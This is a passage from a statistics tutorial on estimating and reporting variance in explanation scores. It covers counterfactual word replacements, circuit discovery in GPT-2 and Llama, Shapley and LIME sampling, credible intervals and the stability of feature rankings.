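The analyst calculates the sample variance of the ten answers to each counterfactual input, dividing by R − 1, and averages the ten results. This gives 0.137, an estimate of the within component. The ten shares of positive answers, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and so on, have a sample variance of 0.116. That figure is slightly too large for the between component, because each share rests on only ten answers and carries some of their noise. On average it equals between + within/R, so

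between ≈ 0.116 − 0.137/10 = 0.102.

Both estimates are close to the true values of 0.127 and 0.1005. When the between component is small, the subtraction can produce a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero.

The standard error is the square root of 0.116/10, or 0.108, and calculating it does not require the subtraction. People often mistakenly treat the 100 answers as independent observations, which gives 0.048, less than half the correct figure. Answers to the same counterfactual input share a replacement word, so they contain less information about the average than answers to 100 different inputs would.

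When software returns only the final score, the analyst can work with whole runs, provided the program lets each stage have its own seed. If each run draws new counterfactual inputs and new answers, the variance of the scores across runs estimates between/K + within/(KR). If the runs share one set of counterfactual inputs and only the answers are new, the variance estimates within/(KR). Subtracting the second variance from the first gives an estimate of between/K. It is safer to average the second variance over several sets of counterfactual inputs, since a single set may happen to contain mostly words for which the answers hardly vary.

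### Crossing the seeds of two sources

Many sources of variation are not nested in each other, so an analyst can use a crossed design, which pairs every seed of one source with every seed of the other. For example, the analyst can test each of several versions of a classifier on the same sets of replacement words.

The numbers in the grid below are invented. The analyst trains the earlier classifier that returns a probability with three seeds (A, B and C), then scores "superb" on each trained classifier with three sets of 100 draws. In each column, all three classifiers receive the same 100 words.

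| Training seed | Draws 1 | Draws 2 | Draws 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 0.07. That figure alone can't show whether more draws would help, but the row and column means can. The variance is 0.0064 for the row means and 0.0009 for the column means, so most of the spread comes from training.

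A small correction makes this exact. For each cell, take the score, subtract its row mean and its column mean, and add the overall mean. The result is the remainder, the part that neither seed explains alone. Here it arises because the three classifiers respond differently to particular words. Dividing the sum of the squared remainders by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a variance of 0.00015. Each row or column mean contains a third of that, so

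training: 0.0064 − 0.00005 = 0.00635, a standard deviation of 0.080

draws: 0.0009 − 0.00005 = 0.00085, a standard deviation of 0.029.

The figure for the draws is close to the 0.032 expected with 100 draws. Using 1,000 draws per run would make each classifier's scores more precise, but the scores would still differ between classifiers by about as much as before.

Swapping the labels, so that the rows are sets of draws and the columns are training seeds, leaves the nine numbers and their pooled spread unchanged. But the draws now have a standard deviation of 0.080, roughly what 16 draws per run would produce, and the obvious remedy is to take more of them. An analyst who changes both seeds at once can't tell the two cases apart. Running only A with the first set of draws, B with the second and C with the third would give 0.31, 0.35 and 0.15 either way.

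The same grid works for SHAP, with one seed for training the model and another for sampling the background rows. If the explained model also samples its answers, each cell needs at least two runs, because otherwise the remainder mixes the noise in the answers with real differences between the classifiers. Three seeds per source give only rough estimates of the components. If the effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a standard deviation spans about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three seeds, and about 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

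### How much scores vary between inputs

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measure how scores vary with the choice of inputs. Both papers score internal components of language models, not features of the input. Their counterfactual inputs, called corrupted inputs in this field, come mostly from templates or added noise, without a generative model. Their figures therefore do not apply to word or image scores, although the stages of the computation are similar.

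One standard task uses sentences such as "Then, Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a ring to", which should continue with "Ana". In the corrupted version, a third name replaces the second "Ben", so the sentence no longer favours "Ana" over "Ben". Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of this change passes through one component of the model, for instance an edge, which is a connection between two parts of the network. The program runs the model on the original sentence x but sets the edge e to the value it would have had under the corrupted sentence x_corr. The score is the resulting change in the output:

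S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

Here M_e is the signal that passes along the edge, and Y is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Ana" and "Ben". S has an exact, fixed value for any one pair of sentences. Méloux and colleagues treat it as a random variable because the pair is a sample from all the pairs that could represent the task. The target is the expectation of S over those pairs.

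In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 edges, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across sentence pairs was often about half its mean. Exact scoring needs separate runs of the model for every edge and every pair, so researchers usually use edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates the scores from gradients. The EAP scores were generally smaller and had a smaller absolute spread, but their standard deviation often exceeded their mean. The sentence pairs were the same, so the extra relative spread came from the approximation.

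These are standard deviations across inputs, so an average over many inputs can still be precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. The figures also combine variation between sentences with variation from the choice of corrupted version, because each sentence came with only one. Separating the two would take several corrupted versions of each sentence.

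A slight shift in an average can change which edges researchers select for a circuit, the small set of edges they consider responsible for a task, because selection involves a cut-off. To measure this effect, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew pairs at random with replacement from the original dataset, so each new dataset contained some pairs several times and others not at all. They built 100 such datasets for each combination of model and task and repeated the whole circuit search on each one using EAP-IG, a refinement that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the original input.

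They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks, which would mean about 14 shared edges for two circuits of 20 edges each. The lowest average was 0.33, for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B on a task about completing a year, where two 20-edge circuits would share about ten. The highest was 1.00, for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where all 100 datasets led to the same circuit.

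A single differing edge lowers the index sharply when circuits are small. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges score only 0.71, and some of the circuits found in the Llama models were about that size. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges may account for some of the instability. The circuits also came from approximate scores, so the 0.561 reflects the approximation as well as the sampling of sentence pairs.

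Freshly generated datasets led to more stable circuits than the bootstrap, with an average overlap of 0.790. Paraphrased prompts gave 0.799, although for fewer tasks. On the five model-task combinations that have both figures, the average was 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But part of the gap may arise because a bootstrap dataset contains on average only about 63% of the distinct pairs in the original.

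### When the spread has a structure

Wu and colleagues argue that some of this variation is not noise but depends on a sentence's template, the pattern from which a program builds it. In subject–verb agreement, the model must continue a sentence with a verb in the right number. One template for this task has the form "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and another "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The researchers took 1,000 sentences from various templates and identified a circuit for each sentence separately. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the study's two other tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

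Averaging over templates hides differences between groups of them. Suppose half the sentences come from each of two groups of templates, and an edge has a mean score of 0.8 in one group and 0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. The overall mean is 0.4. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is 0.16 between the groups plus 0.01 within them, so the difference between groups accounts for 94% of it. Adding more sentences would bring the standard error of the mean close to zero, but few if any sentences would score near 0.4.

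This may seem to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. One possible explanation is that averages over similar mixtures of templates can agree even when the circuits for single templates do not. The measurements do not settle this, because the two groups used different scoring methods and prompt sets.

Word scores can have the same structure. The average effect of "superb" over many reviews may combine a large positive effect in plain praise with a negative one after "far from". An analyst who suspects this can group the reviews before averaging and estimate the variance between groups in the same way as the variance between counterfactual inputs.

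Wu and colleagues could reduce another part of the instability. EAP-IG weights the gradient at every step equally, although the signal on an edge may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method weights each gradient by how much the signal changed in that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from a set of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

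They also trace some extreme values to division by a small number. They measure a circuit's quality by dividing the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's by the size of the full model's response to the corruption. A perfect result is 0, but the ratio reached about 80 for one sentence pair. Such values occurred mostly where the full model barely responded, and the gaps before division tended to be small in those cases. Attribution scores expressed as a share of a total effect can become erratic for the same reason.

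### Error bars from frozen draws

If an analyst generates one set of counterfactual inputs and reuses it in every run, the error bar omits the variation that comes from generating the inputs. Analysts may reuse a set because generating a new one can be slow or expensive.

For the language model that answers "positive" or "negative", a stored set of ten counterfactual inputs might contain "wonderful" eight times and "passable" and "wooden" once each. Such a set isn't unusual, since about 15% of sets of ten contain "wooden" at most once. The expected share of positive answers for this set is 0.79, so the score averages around 0.13 over repeated runs, instead of the target of 0.27. With ten answers per input, the scores from these runs have a standard deviation of 0.034. The analyst reports 0.13 ± 0.034, which is about four standard errors from the target. An error bar that included the variation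 from the choice of words would have been about 0.106, three times as wide. The original classifier returns a fixed probability, so every rerun on the stored set would give the same score and the error bar would be zero.

The law of total variance shows what is missing. Write P for the stored pool:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | P)] + Var(E[score | P]).

An analyst can estimate only the first term from repeated runs on one pool. More runs, or more answers in each run, make that estimate more precise but don't help estimate the second term, which measures how much the expected score would change if the analyst built a new pool.

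Jia and Pei demonstrate the effect with their data providers. One version of their method uses freshly sampled records in every round. In the other, each provider supplies a pool of records once, and every round resamples from it. They measured the true variability by repeating the whole procedure with new pools. On the wine data with 1,000 orders, going from 50 rounds to 200 cut the variance by 73% with fresh records. With stored pools, the variance did not fall (0.0000202 at 50 rounds and 0.0000209 at 200). The slight rise means little because the figures are based on only five repetitions.

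Storing and reusing a pool can still be the better choice. When Jia and Pei limited access to 2,500 records, fresh sampling allowed only four rounds, and its variance was about ten times that of the stored pools with 200 rounds. However, an accurate error bar for the pooled score requires several pools.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured how misleading the narrower error bar can be. In part of their work, a language model wrote two initial programs for each of 120 puzzles, and a search procedure then modified them without calling the model again. When they repeated only the search, four times on one stored set of initial programs, the number of puzzles solved had a standard deviation of 0.19. When the model wrote a new set each time, for three sets, the standard deviation was 2.24, almost twelve times as large. Three and four repetitions are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but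 the difference is too large to ignore.

A program can appear to repeat every stage while keeping one fixed. In the eight runs with the same seed and initial programs, the number of solved puzzles had a standard deviation of 1.86. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues estimate that an offset shared by all repetitions within a run has a standard deviation of 1.63, and that its variance and the remaining variance add up to the total. Averaging three repetitions within a run doesn't reduce the shared offset, so it lowers the standard error only from 1.86 to 1.71.

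To avoid the problem, an analyst can give each stage its own seed and change all the seeds in at least a few complete runs. If the analyst has only one stored set of counterfactual inputs, the error bar describes the score for that set and should be labeled accordingly.

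## Averaging the draws and attaching an interval

If the generator's draws cause most of the variation in the score for "superb", averaging over more draws will reduce it. The analyst then has to decide how many draws to take and how to report the remaining error.

### Choosing the number of draws

The standard error equals the standard deviation across draws divided by √n, so the analyst can work backwards from a required precision. In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If the score should fall within a margin h of the target quantity in about 95% of runs, 1.96 standard errors must equal h. Solving for n gives

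n = (1.96 × s / h)²,

where s is the standard deviation across draws. In the running example s is 0.317, so a margin of 0.05 takes 155 draws.

| Draws | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

In practice the analyst doesn't know s and estimates it from a pilot sample. Suppose a pilot of 20 draws contains "wonderful" 13 times, "passable" twice and "wooden" five times. The standard deviation of these 20 effects is 0.312, and the formula gives 150 draws, so the analyst takes 130 more. If the full set contains "wonderful" 92 times, "passable" 14 times and "wooden" 44 times, the score is 0.263 and its standard error is 0.026. The 95% interval runs from 0.212 to 0.313, a margin of 0.051. This is slightly more than planned because the pilot's standard deviation was a little too small.

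How far off a pilot can be depends on its size and on the shape of the distribution. Jia and Pei give the variance of a sample variance s² calculated from m independent values:

Var(s²) = (1/m) × (μ₄ − σ⁴ × (m − 3)/(m − 1)).

Here σ⁴ is the square of the true variance, and μ₄ is the expected fourth power of the distance from the mean. In the running example, s² is typically off by about 17% with a pilot of 20 draws and by 44% with a pilot of five. Since n is proportional to s², it is off by the same percentage. Because μ₄ involves a fourth power, a single rare value far from the mean can dominate it, so pilots are least reliable when large effects are rare.

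An analyst who distrusts the pilot can skip it and take 385 draws. That is enough for a margin of 0.05 with any word in any review, because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

### Normal, t and bootstrap intervals

The interval above relies on three properties that *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes for a wide class of attribution scores. The average of random samples is unbiased, its distribution approaches a normal distribution as the number of samples grows, and the sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the true variance.

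With few draws, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain. The t interval accounts for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.26 for ten draws and 4.30 for three. These multipliers are exact only if the individual effects follow a normal distribution, and those in the running example don't, since they can only be 0.02, 0.42 or 0.72. With so few possible values, we can calculate the interval's actual coverage by adding up the probabilities of all samples whose 95% interval contains 0.27.

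| Draws | Normal interval contains 0.27 | t interval contains 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 93.5% |

The bootstrap doesn't require a formula for the standard error. The analyst resamples the observed effects with replacement several thousand times, recalculates the score each time, and takes the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. The bootstrap is useful when the score is not a plain average, such as the standard deviation across draws reported as a measure of sensitivity. Log-odds scores that average the probabilities first don't require it, because the analyst can convert the ends of the interval for the average output. With 100 draws and an average output of 0.65, that interval runs from 0.588 to 0.712, and the log-odds score of 1.82 gets an interval from 1.54 to 2.09.

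The bootstrap cannot produce a replacement word that was not in the original draws. With three draws in the running example, the bootstrap interval contains the target in 72.0% of runs, no more often than the normal interval.

The analyst must also resample independent units. When a language model gives ten answers to each of ten counterfactual inputs, the units are the ten inputs, each with all its answers. Resampling the 100 answers separately would make the interval far too narrow.

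All three intervals reflect only the variation between draws, not generator bias, retraining of the classifier or the choice of reviews. In the earlier example of generator bias, an interval from 10,000 draws would almost never contain the intended value of 0.31.

### When every draw agrees

With three draws, the language model returns "wonderful" every time in 21.6% of runs (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The analyst then reports a score of 0.02 with an estimated error of zero, although the target is 0.27. The normal, t and bootstrap intervals all have zero width, so these runs appear more precise than any others.

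The probability of such a run falls to 7.8% with five draws and 0.6% with ten. Such runs matter more if the analyst keeps sampling until the margin looks small enough. Under a rule that checks the margin from the third draw onwards and stops once it is below 0.05, 24.4% of runs stop at the third draw, because three identical draws of any word give a margin of zero. Goldwasser and Hooker warn of a related error in significance testing, where sampling until a result becomes significant means testing the data many times, which raises the false positive rate above the stated rate. A fixed n avoids both errors, provided that the pilot used to choose it is not tiny. A stopping rule for the margin should require at least several dozen draws.

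A generator that puts most of its probability on a few words will repeat those words in most draws. Other words rarely come up, but they may have the largest effects. Analysts who inspect their draws may consider the duplicates wasted, or consider one replacement with a huge effect an outlier, but both patterns come from how the generator distributes its probability.

Suppose that for some other word the generator returns a harmless synonym with probability 0.99 and a word that lowers the output by 0.9 with probability 0.01. The target score is then 0.009. In 37% of runs with 100 draws, the damaging word never appears, and the analyst reports a score of zero with an estimated error of zero. In the other runs, each appearance of the damaging word adds 0.009 to the score.

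The analyst should keep duplicate draws, because their frequency reflects how probable each word is. In the running example, counting each distinct word once gives 0.39 instead of 0.27. The analyst should also keep the rare effect, because removing it as an outlier biases the score in the other direction. A classifier with fixed outputs returns the same number for the same text, so the program can store that number and reuse it for duplicates instead of running the classifier again. If the explained model samples its answers, each duplicate needs a new answer.

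When all the draws agree, an upper limit on the target can still be calculated. Let q be the total probability of replacements with a different effect. The chance of missing them all in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q is 0.63 for three draws, and when q is roughly 3/n for large n. If every draw lowers the classifier's output by 0.02, and the output can fall by at most 0.92, the target could be as high as 0.02 + 0.90 × q. That limit is 0.59 after three identical draws, which rules out very little, and 0.05 after 100.

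### Listing the replacements instead of sampling them

When only one word is masked, the analyst can compute the target quantity exactly by summing over the language model's vocabulary, as Kim and colleagues do, instead of sampling. The standard error is then zero. For BERT, this takes up to 30,522 classifier calls per word, which is practical for a small classifier and a short review.

A shorter list costs less but introduces bias. Suppose the analyst drops words with a total probability of ε and rescales the rest. If A is the mean effect of the words kept and B the mean effect of the words dropped, then

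error = A − [(1 − ε) × A + ε × B] = ε × (A − B).

Dropping "passable" in the running example gives 0.1 × (0.253 − 0.42), or −0.017, which is why the score fell from 0.27 to 0.25 earlier. On the probability scale A and B can differ by at most 1, so the error is never larger than ε. For the ten-word lists that Pham and colleagues used, that limit would be between 0.08 and 0.19, depending on the dataset. The error is the same in every run, so repeating the computation will not reveal it. But the analyst knows ε and can report it as the limit on the error.

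A combination of the two methods removes this bias. The analyst lists the most probable words and samples from the remainder:

score = Σ p(w) × D(w) over the listed words + ε × (mean effect of m draws from the remainder).

The standard error is ε × s / √m, where s is now the standard deviation within the remainder. Suppose the analyst in the running example can make ten classifier calls. One is used for "wonderful" and nine for draws from the other two words, whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.130. The standard error is 0.4 × 0.130 / 3, or 0.017, compared with 0.100 for ten ordinary draws. Ordinary sampling would need 335 draws to match it. It is also no longer possible for every draw in a run to be "wonderful".

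Listing every possible replacement works only for short gaps. Two adjacent gaps can be filled with about 932 million pairs of entries from BERT's vocabulary, and three with about 28 trillion combinations. An image region has even more possible contents. The analyst has to sample in these cases.

### Splitting a budget between inputs and answers

When the explained model samples its answers, the analyst chooses both the number of counterfactual inputs, K, and the number of answers to each, R. Suppose it costs c₁ to generate a counterfactual input and c₂ to obtain an answer. The total cost is K × (c₁ + R × c₂), and the nested formula gives a variance of (between + within/R) / K. Multiplying the two removes K:

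variance × cost = (between + within/R) × (c₁ + R × c₂).

The R that makes this product smallest gives the lowest variance for any budget. Only two terms of the expanded product depend on R, namely between × c₂ × R, which rises with R, and within × c₁ / R, which falls. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

R = √( (c₁ × within) / (c₂ × between) ).

In the running example, the within component is 0.127 and the between component is 0.1005. If inputs and answers cost the same, R is 1.1, so the analyst should ask for one answer per input. If an input costs 20 times as much as an answer, for example because a large model has to write it, R is 5. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 1,000 answers buys in that case.

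| Answers per input (R) | Inputs (K) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 33 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.065 |

The standard error changes little around the best value, so rough estimates of the two components are good enough. The estimates of 0.137 and 0.102 from the ten-by-ten example also lead to five answers per input. For a classifier with fixed outputs, the within component is zero, so one output per input is enough.

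### Reducing the variance of each draw

Listing some words and sampling the rest is a special case of stratified sampling. The analyst divides the possible replacements into groups, called strata, samples from each and weights the group averages by the groups' probabilities. If stratum h has probability p_h, standard deviation σ_h and n_h draws, then

Var(score) = Σ p_h² × σ_h² / n_h.

Variation between strata no longer adds to the variance, because the analyst fixes each stratum's weight in advance. For a given total number of draws, the variance is lowest when n_h is proportional to p_h × σ_h, which is called Neyman allocation. It puts more draws in strata that are both probable and varied.

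A control variate achieves a similar effect by correcting the average afterwards. The analyst needs a second quantity, g, that is correlated with the classifier's output and has a known mean. In the running example, g could be 1 if the replacement is on a list of positive words and 0 otherwise. Only "wonderful" is on the list, so the language model's probabilities give g a mean of 0.6 without a single classifier call. The corrected average output is

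average of f − b × (average of g − 0.6),

where b is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of g, here 0.15/0.24 = 0.625.

Suppose 100 draws contain "wonderful" 70 times, "passable" eight times and "wooden" 22 times. The average output is 0.714, which gives a score of 0.21. But "wonderful" came up in 70% of draws instead of the expected 60%, so the correction subtracts 0.625 × 0.1 from the average output. This raises the score to 0.27. A control variate multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between f and g. Here ρ² is 0.93, so the standard error with 100 draws falls from 0.032 to 0.008.

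For longer gaps, the analyst can estimate the mean of g by checking a very large number of sampled replacements against the word list, as long as the generator takes little compute to run. The slope b usually has to be estimated from data too. Using the same draws introduces a small bias that shrinks as n grows. If every draw is "wonderful", b can't be estimated from those draws because g never varies.

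### Shapley estimators also sample coalitions

The same ideas apply to coalitions, which Shapley-value methods usually sample. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes the common practice of grouping coalitions by size and dividing the sampling budget by stratum size or by Neyman allocation. Under plain sampling with m samples, the variance of the estimate falls as 1/m and its standard error as 1/√m, although the paper gives 1/√m as the rate for the variance.

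Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, derive an exact variance for a stratified estimator. They split the score of a feature i into two averages, the value of coalitions that contain i and the value of those that don't, and stratify both by coalition size. Each sampled coalition then helps estimate every feature's score, since each feature is either in it or not. With d features, the algorithm evaluates all coalitions of size 1, d − 1 and d, because there are only 2d + 1 of them.

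Write ℓ for the number of other features in a coalition, σ² for the variance of v(S) within a stratum and m for the number of coalitions sampled from it. A plus marks strata with feature i and a minus those without it. Given the sample counts, the variance of the estimated score is

Var(score of i) = (1/d²) × Σ ( σ²₊,ℓ / m₊,ℓ + σ²₋,ℓ₊₁ / m₋,ℓ₊₁ ), where ℓ runs from 1 to d − 3.

"The acting is superb" has four words, so d is 4 and the sum has a single term. Everything is exact except the part estimated from the six two-word coalitions, three with "superb" and three without. If both strata had a variance of 0.1 and the analyst made five draws from each, the estimate's variance would be (0.02 + 0.02)/16 = 0.0025 and its standard error 0.05. An analyst would evaluate all six coalitions for a text this short, but a 14-word review has 16,384 coalitions.

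Kolpaczki and colleagues evaluated all 16,384 coalitions for three explanation tasks, including one on film reviews, to measure how far the estimates were from the true scores. A version that never samples the same coalition twice performed about as well as KernelSHAP, which estimates all scores in one weighted regression, and both beat the other methods tested. The formula above assumes coalitions can repeat, so it will generally overstate the variance of this version.

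Neyman allocation requires the variance of each stratum, which the analyst doesn't know beforehand. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a two-stage solution, in which a first round of samples is used to estimate the variances and a second round is allocated accordingly. This may gain little for feature attribution. In an experiment reported in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), an algorithm learned from pilot samples how often to sample each coalition size. On three feature-attribution datasets, the learned probabilities were nearly uniform across sizes, and at most 6.7% of the probability would have had to move to make them exactly uniform. On a task that scored training data, 45.7% would have had to move.

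Other ways to reduce computation make the draws dependent, which affects the standard error. *CUBE* (2025) mentions pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. The analyst should then calculate the standard error from the pair averages. SHAP's own sampler combines listing coalitions with sampling them. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), it starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and determines at each step whether to evaluate a whole block of them.

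The formula of Kolpaczki and colleagues also assumes that v(S) is a fixed number for each coalition. That was true in their experiments, which deleted words, greyed out image regions or inserted average values. With a generator, v(S) is an estimate. If the program takes r fresh draws for every coalition, each σ² in the formula becomes the variance between coalitions plus 1/r times the average variance of a single draw. The strata that were exact also become random and need their own variance terms.

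Evaluating every coalition therefore does not make the scores exact. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for spatiotemporal models, evaluates all coalitions (up to 4,096) when there are 12 features or fewer, with five draws from the generator for each coalition. The scores are exact for those five draws, but another five would give different scores. The benchmark also averages the five replacements into one input and runs the classifier once on it. The scores therefore explain the classifier's output for an averaged replacement, and even their expected values can depend on the number of draws.

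When the formula is unwieldy, the analyst can repeat the whole computation ten times, with new coalitions and new draws each time, and calculate a t interval from the ten scores. This accounts for variation from both kinds of sampling and works for any estimator, but it doesn't show which kind contributes more.

### Credible intervals from a surrogate model

LIME takes its attribution scores from the coefficients of a fitted linear model, called the surrogate, rather than from an average. To fit the surrogate, LIME creates many altered versions of the input, called perturbations, each with a random set of features removed, and runs the classifier on all of them. The surrogate predicts the classifier's output from which features are present, and the fit gives more weight to perturbations close to the original input. KernelSHAP works the same way with different weights.

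Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned both methods into Bayesian regressions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Let z be a list of ones and zeros that records which features a perturbation keeps, φ the list of scores, y the classifier's output and π(z) the weight. The model is

y = φ · z + error, where the error is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z).

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible different values of φ and σ² are before any data are observed. Combining the prior with the observed outputs gives a posterior distribution for each score. The posterior mean equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP score if the weights are the same. The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval, which contains the score with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

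Slack and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing the number of perturbations. The analyst starts with S perturbations, fits the surrogate and calculates

further perturbations = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S,

where s² is the weighted average squared error of the surrogate, π̄ the average weight and W the required precision. This is the pilot formula again, with a 4 because the rule treats each feature as kept with probability one half. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of a regression coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its input. With S = 200, s² = 0.04, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.05, the rule asks for 292 more. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but as the formula stands it is the distance from the score to either end. An analyst who wants the full width to be W needs about four times as many perturbations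 in total.

In a test on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, the rule produced intervals close to the requested size. The number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 per image at the lowest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at higher ones. A single default number would therefore be more than some images need and far too small for others.

To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues ran BayesLIME and BayesSHAP with 100 perturbations on tabular data and images. They counted how often the 95% intervals contained the score that the same method produced with 10,000 perturbations. Across datasets and image classes, this share ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. The intervals therefore capture the error from using few perturbations fairly well, but the test doesn't check whether the scores describe the classifier correctly.

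A linear surrogate can fit a classifier badly however many perturbations it uses. Slack and colleagues model this misfit separately, as an error term. With more perturbations, the credible intervals for the scores shrink towards zero width, but the misfit remains. Variation from a generator enters the error term only if each perturbation gets fresh replacement values. If the program fills every gap from one stored set, the interval omits that variation, as do repeated runs on frozen draws. Slack and colleagues also found that strong priors made the intervals unreliable.

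Choosing perturbations deliberately can make the intervals shrink faster. BayesLIME can favour perturbations whose outputs the surrogate is least sure about. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, propose a method called EAGLE that also takes closeness to the original input into account. At each step it generates 1,000 candidates and runs the classifier on the ten with the largest values of

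π(z) × zᵀVz,

where V is the posterior covariance matrix of the scores, up to the factor σ². The second part of the product is large when a perturbation involves features whose scores are still uncertain. Their theoretical analysis also shows that the square-root rule survives. The number of perturbations sufficient for a given accuracy still grows with the square of the precision required, and roughly in proportion to the number of features.

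Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on four tabular and two image datasets, using 50 inputs from each. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 classifier calls to reduce the posterior uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. They measured this uncertainty by the determinant of V, which depends on the perturbations chosen and their weights but not on the classifier's outputs. Because EAGLE selects perturbations to shrink V, needing fewer calls is weak evidence about whether its scores are more accurate.

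The comparison of repeated runs is more informative. Chugh and colleagues again used the Jaccard index, this time to measure how much the five top-ranked features overlapped between runs. EAGLE had the highest overlap on four of the six datasets, with averages between 0.775 and 0.861. A method based on decision trees did better on the COMPAS criminal-justice data (0.834 against 0.802), and a variant of LIME did better on ImageNet photographs (0.920 against 0.825). In their main experiments, Chugh and colleagues did not check how often EAGLE's intervals contain a reference score, so there is less evidence for its intervals than for BayesLIME's.

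EAGLE also takes time to choose its perturbations. With 500 classifier calls on the COMPAS data, one explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with ordinary LIME. If LIME's runtime kept growing at the same rate as it did between 50 and 500 perturbations, LIME could process roughly 40,000 in 8.2 seconds, which would make its standard error about nine times smaller than with 500. Careful selection is worthwhile when each call to the explained model is slow or expensive, but with a fast classifier the analyst will usually get a more precise score by drawing more random perturbations.

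## Deciding whether one feature really outranks another

An interval shows how precisely an analyst knows one score. But readers of explanations mostly look at the order of the features, which can change from run to run even when each score is fairly precise.

### Rankings change more easily than scores

Suppose the analyst also scores "acting" in "The acting is superb", and that its target quantity is 0.20 with a standard deviation across draws of 0.20. "Superb", at 0.27, should rank first by a gap of 0.07. With 20 independent draws for each word, the standard error of the gap is

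√(0.1005/20 + 0.04/20) = 0.084.

This is larger than the gap itself, so "acting" comes out ahead in about one run in five.

| Draws per word | Standard error of the gap | Runs with the wrong order | Runs that detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.084 | 20% | 13% |
| 111 | 0.036 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 225 | 0.025 | 0.3% | 80% |

An analyst detects the gap if the estimated gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold at the 5% level. With 111 draws per word, the true gap equals that threshold. The estimate exceeds the true gap about half the time, so the analyst has only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

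The gaps between neighbouring scores also shrink as the number of features grows. If ten words had scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.27, neighbours would be 0.03 apart. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and 20 draws per word, about three of the nine neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order in a typical run. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) confirmed this pattern on synthetic data. When they added features but kept the true scores between 0 and 0.4, fewer of the top ranks stayed reliable.

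If two features have exactly the same target, each comes out ahead in half of all runs, no matter how many draws each run uses. Near-ties may explain a result in *The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020), which ranked features with three methods and up to 1,000 iterations per run. The variance of the ranks fell as the iterations increased, but it did not reach zero on three of the four datasets. In the synthetic data, 20 of the 40 features were pure noise, so those 20 may have had no true order.

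To measure how far down a ranking is reliable, Conti and colleagues run an attribution method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The distance between two distributions is 1 minus the ratio of the area they share to the area they cover together. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A ranking is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features for which the distance between every pair's distributions exceeds a chosen threshold.

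This measure applies to single runs. With 20 draws per run, the distance between "superb" and "acting" is about 0.65. An analyst who pools 50 such runs has 1,000 draws per word and can be almost certain of the order, but the distance is still 0.65.

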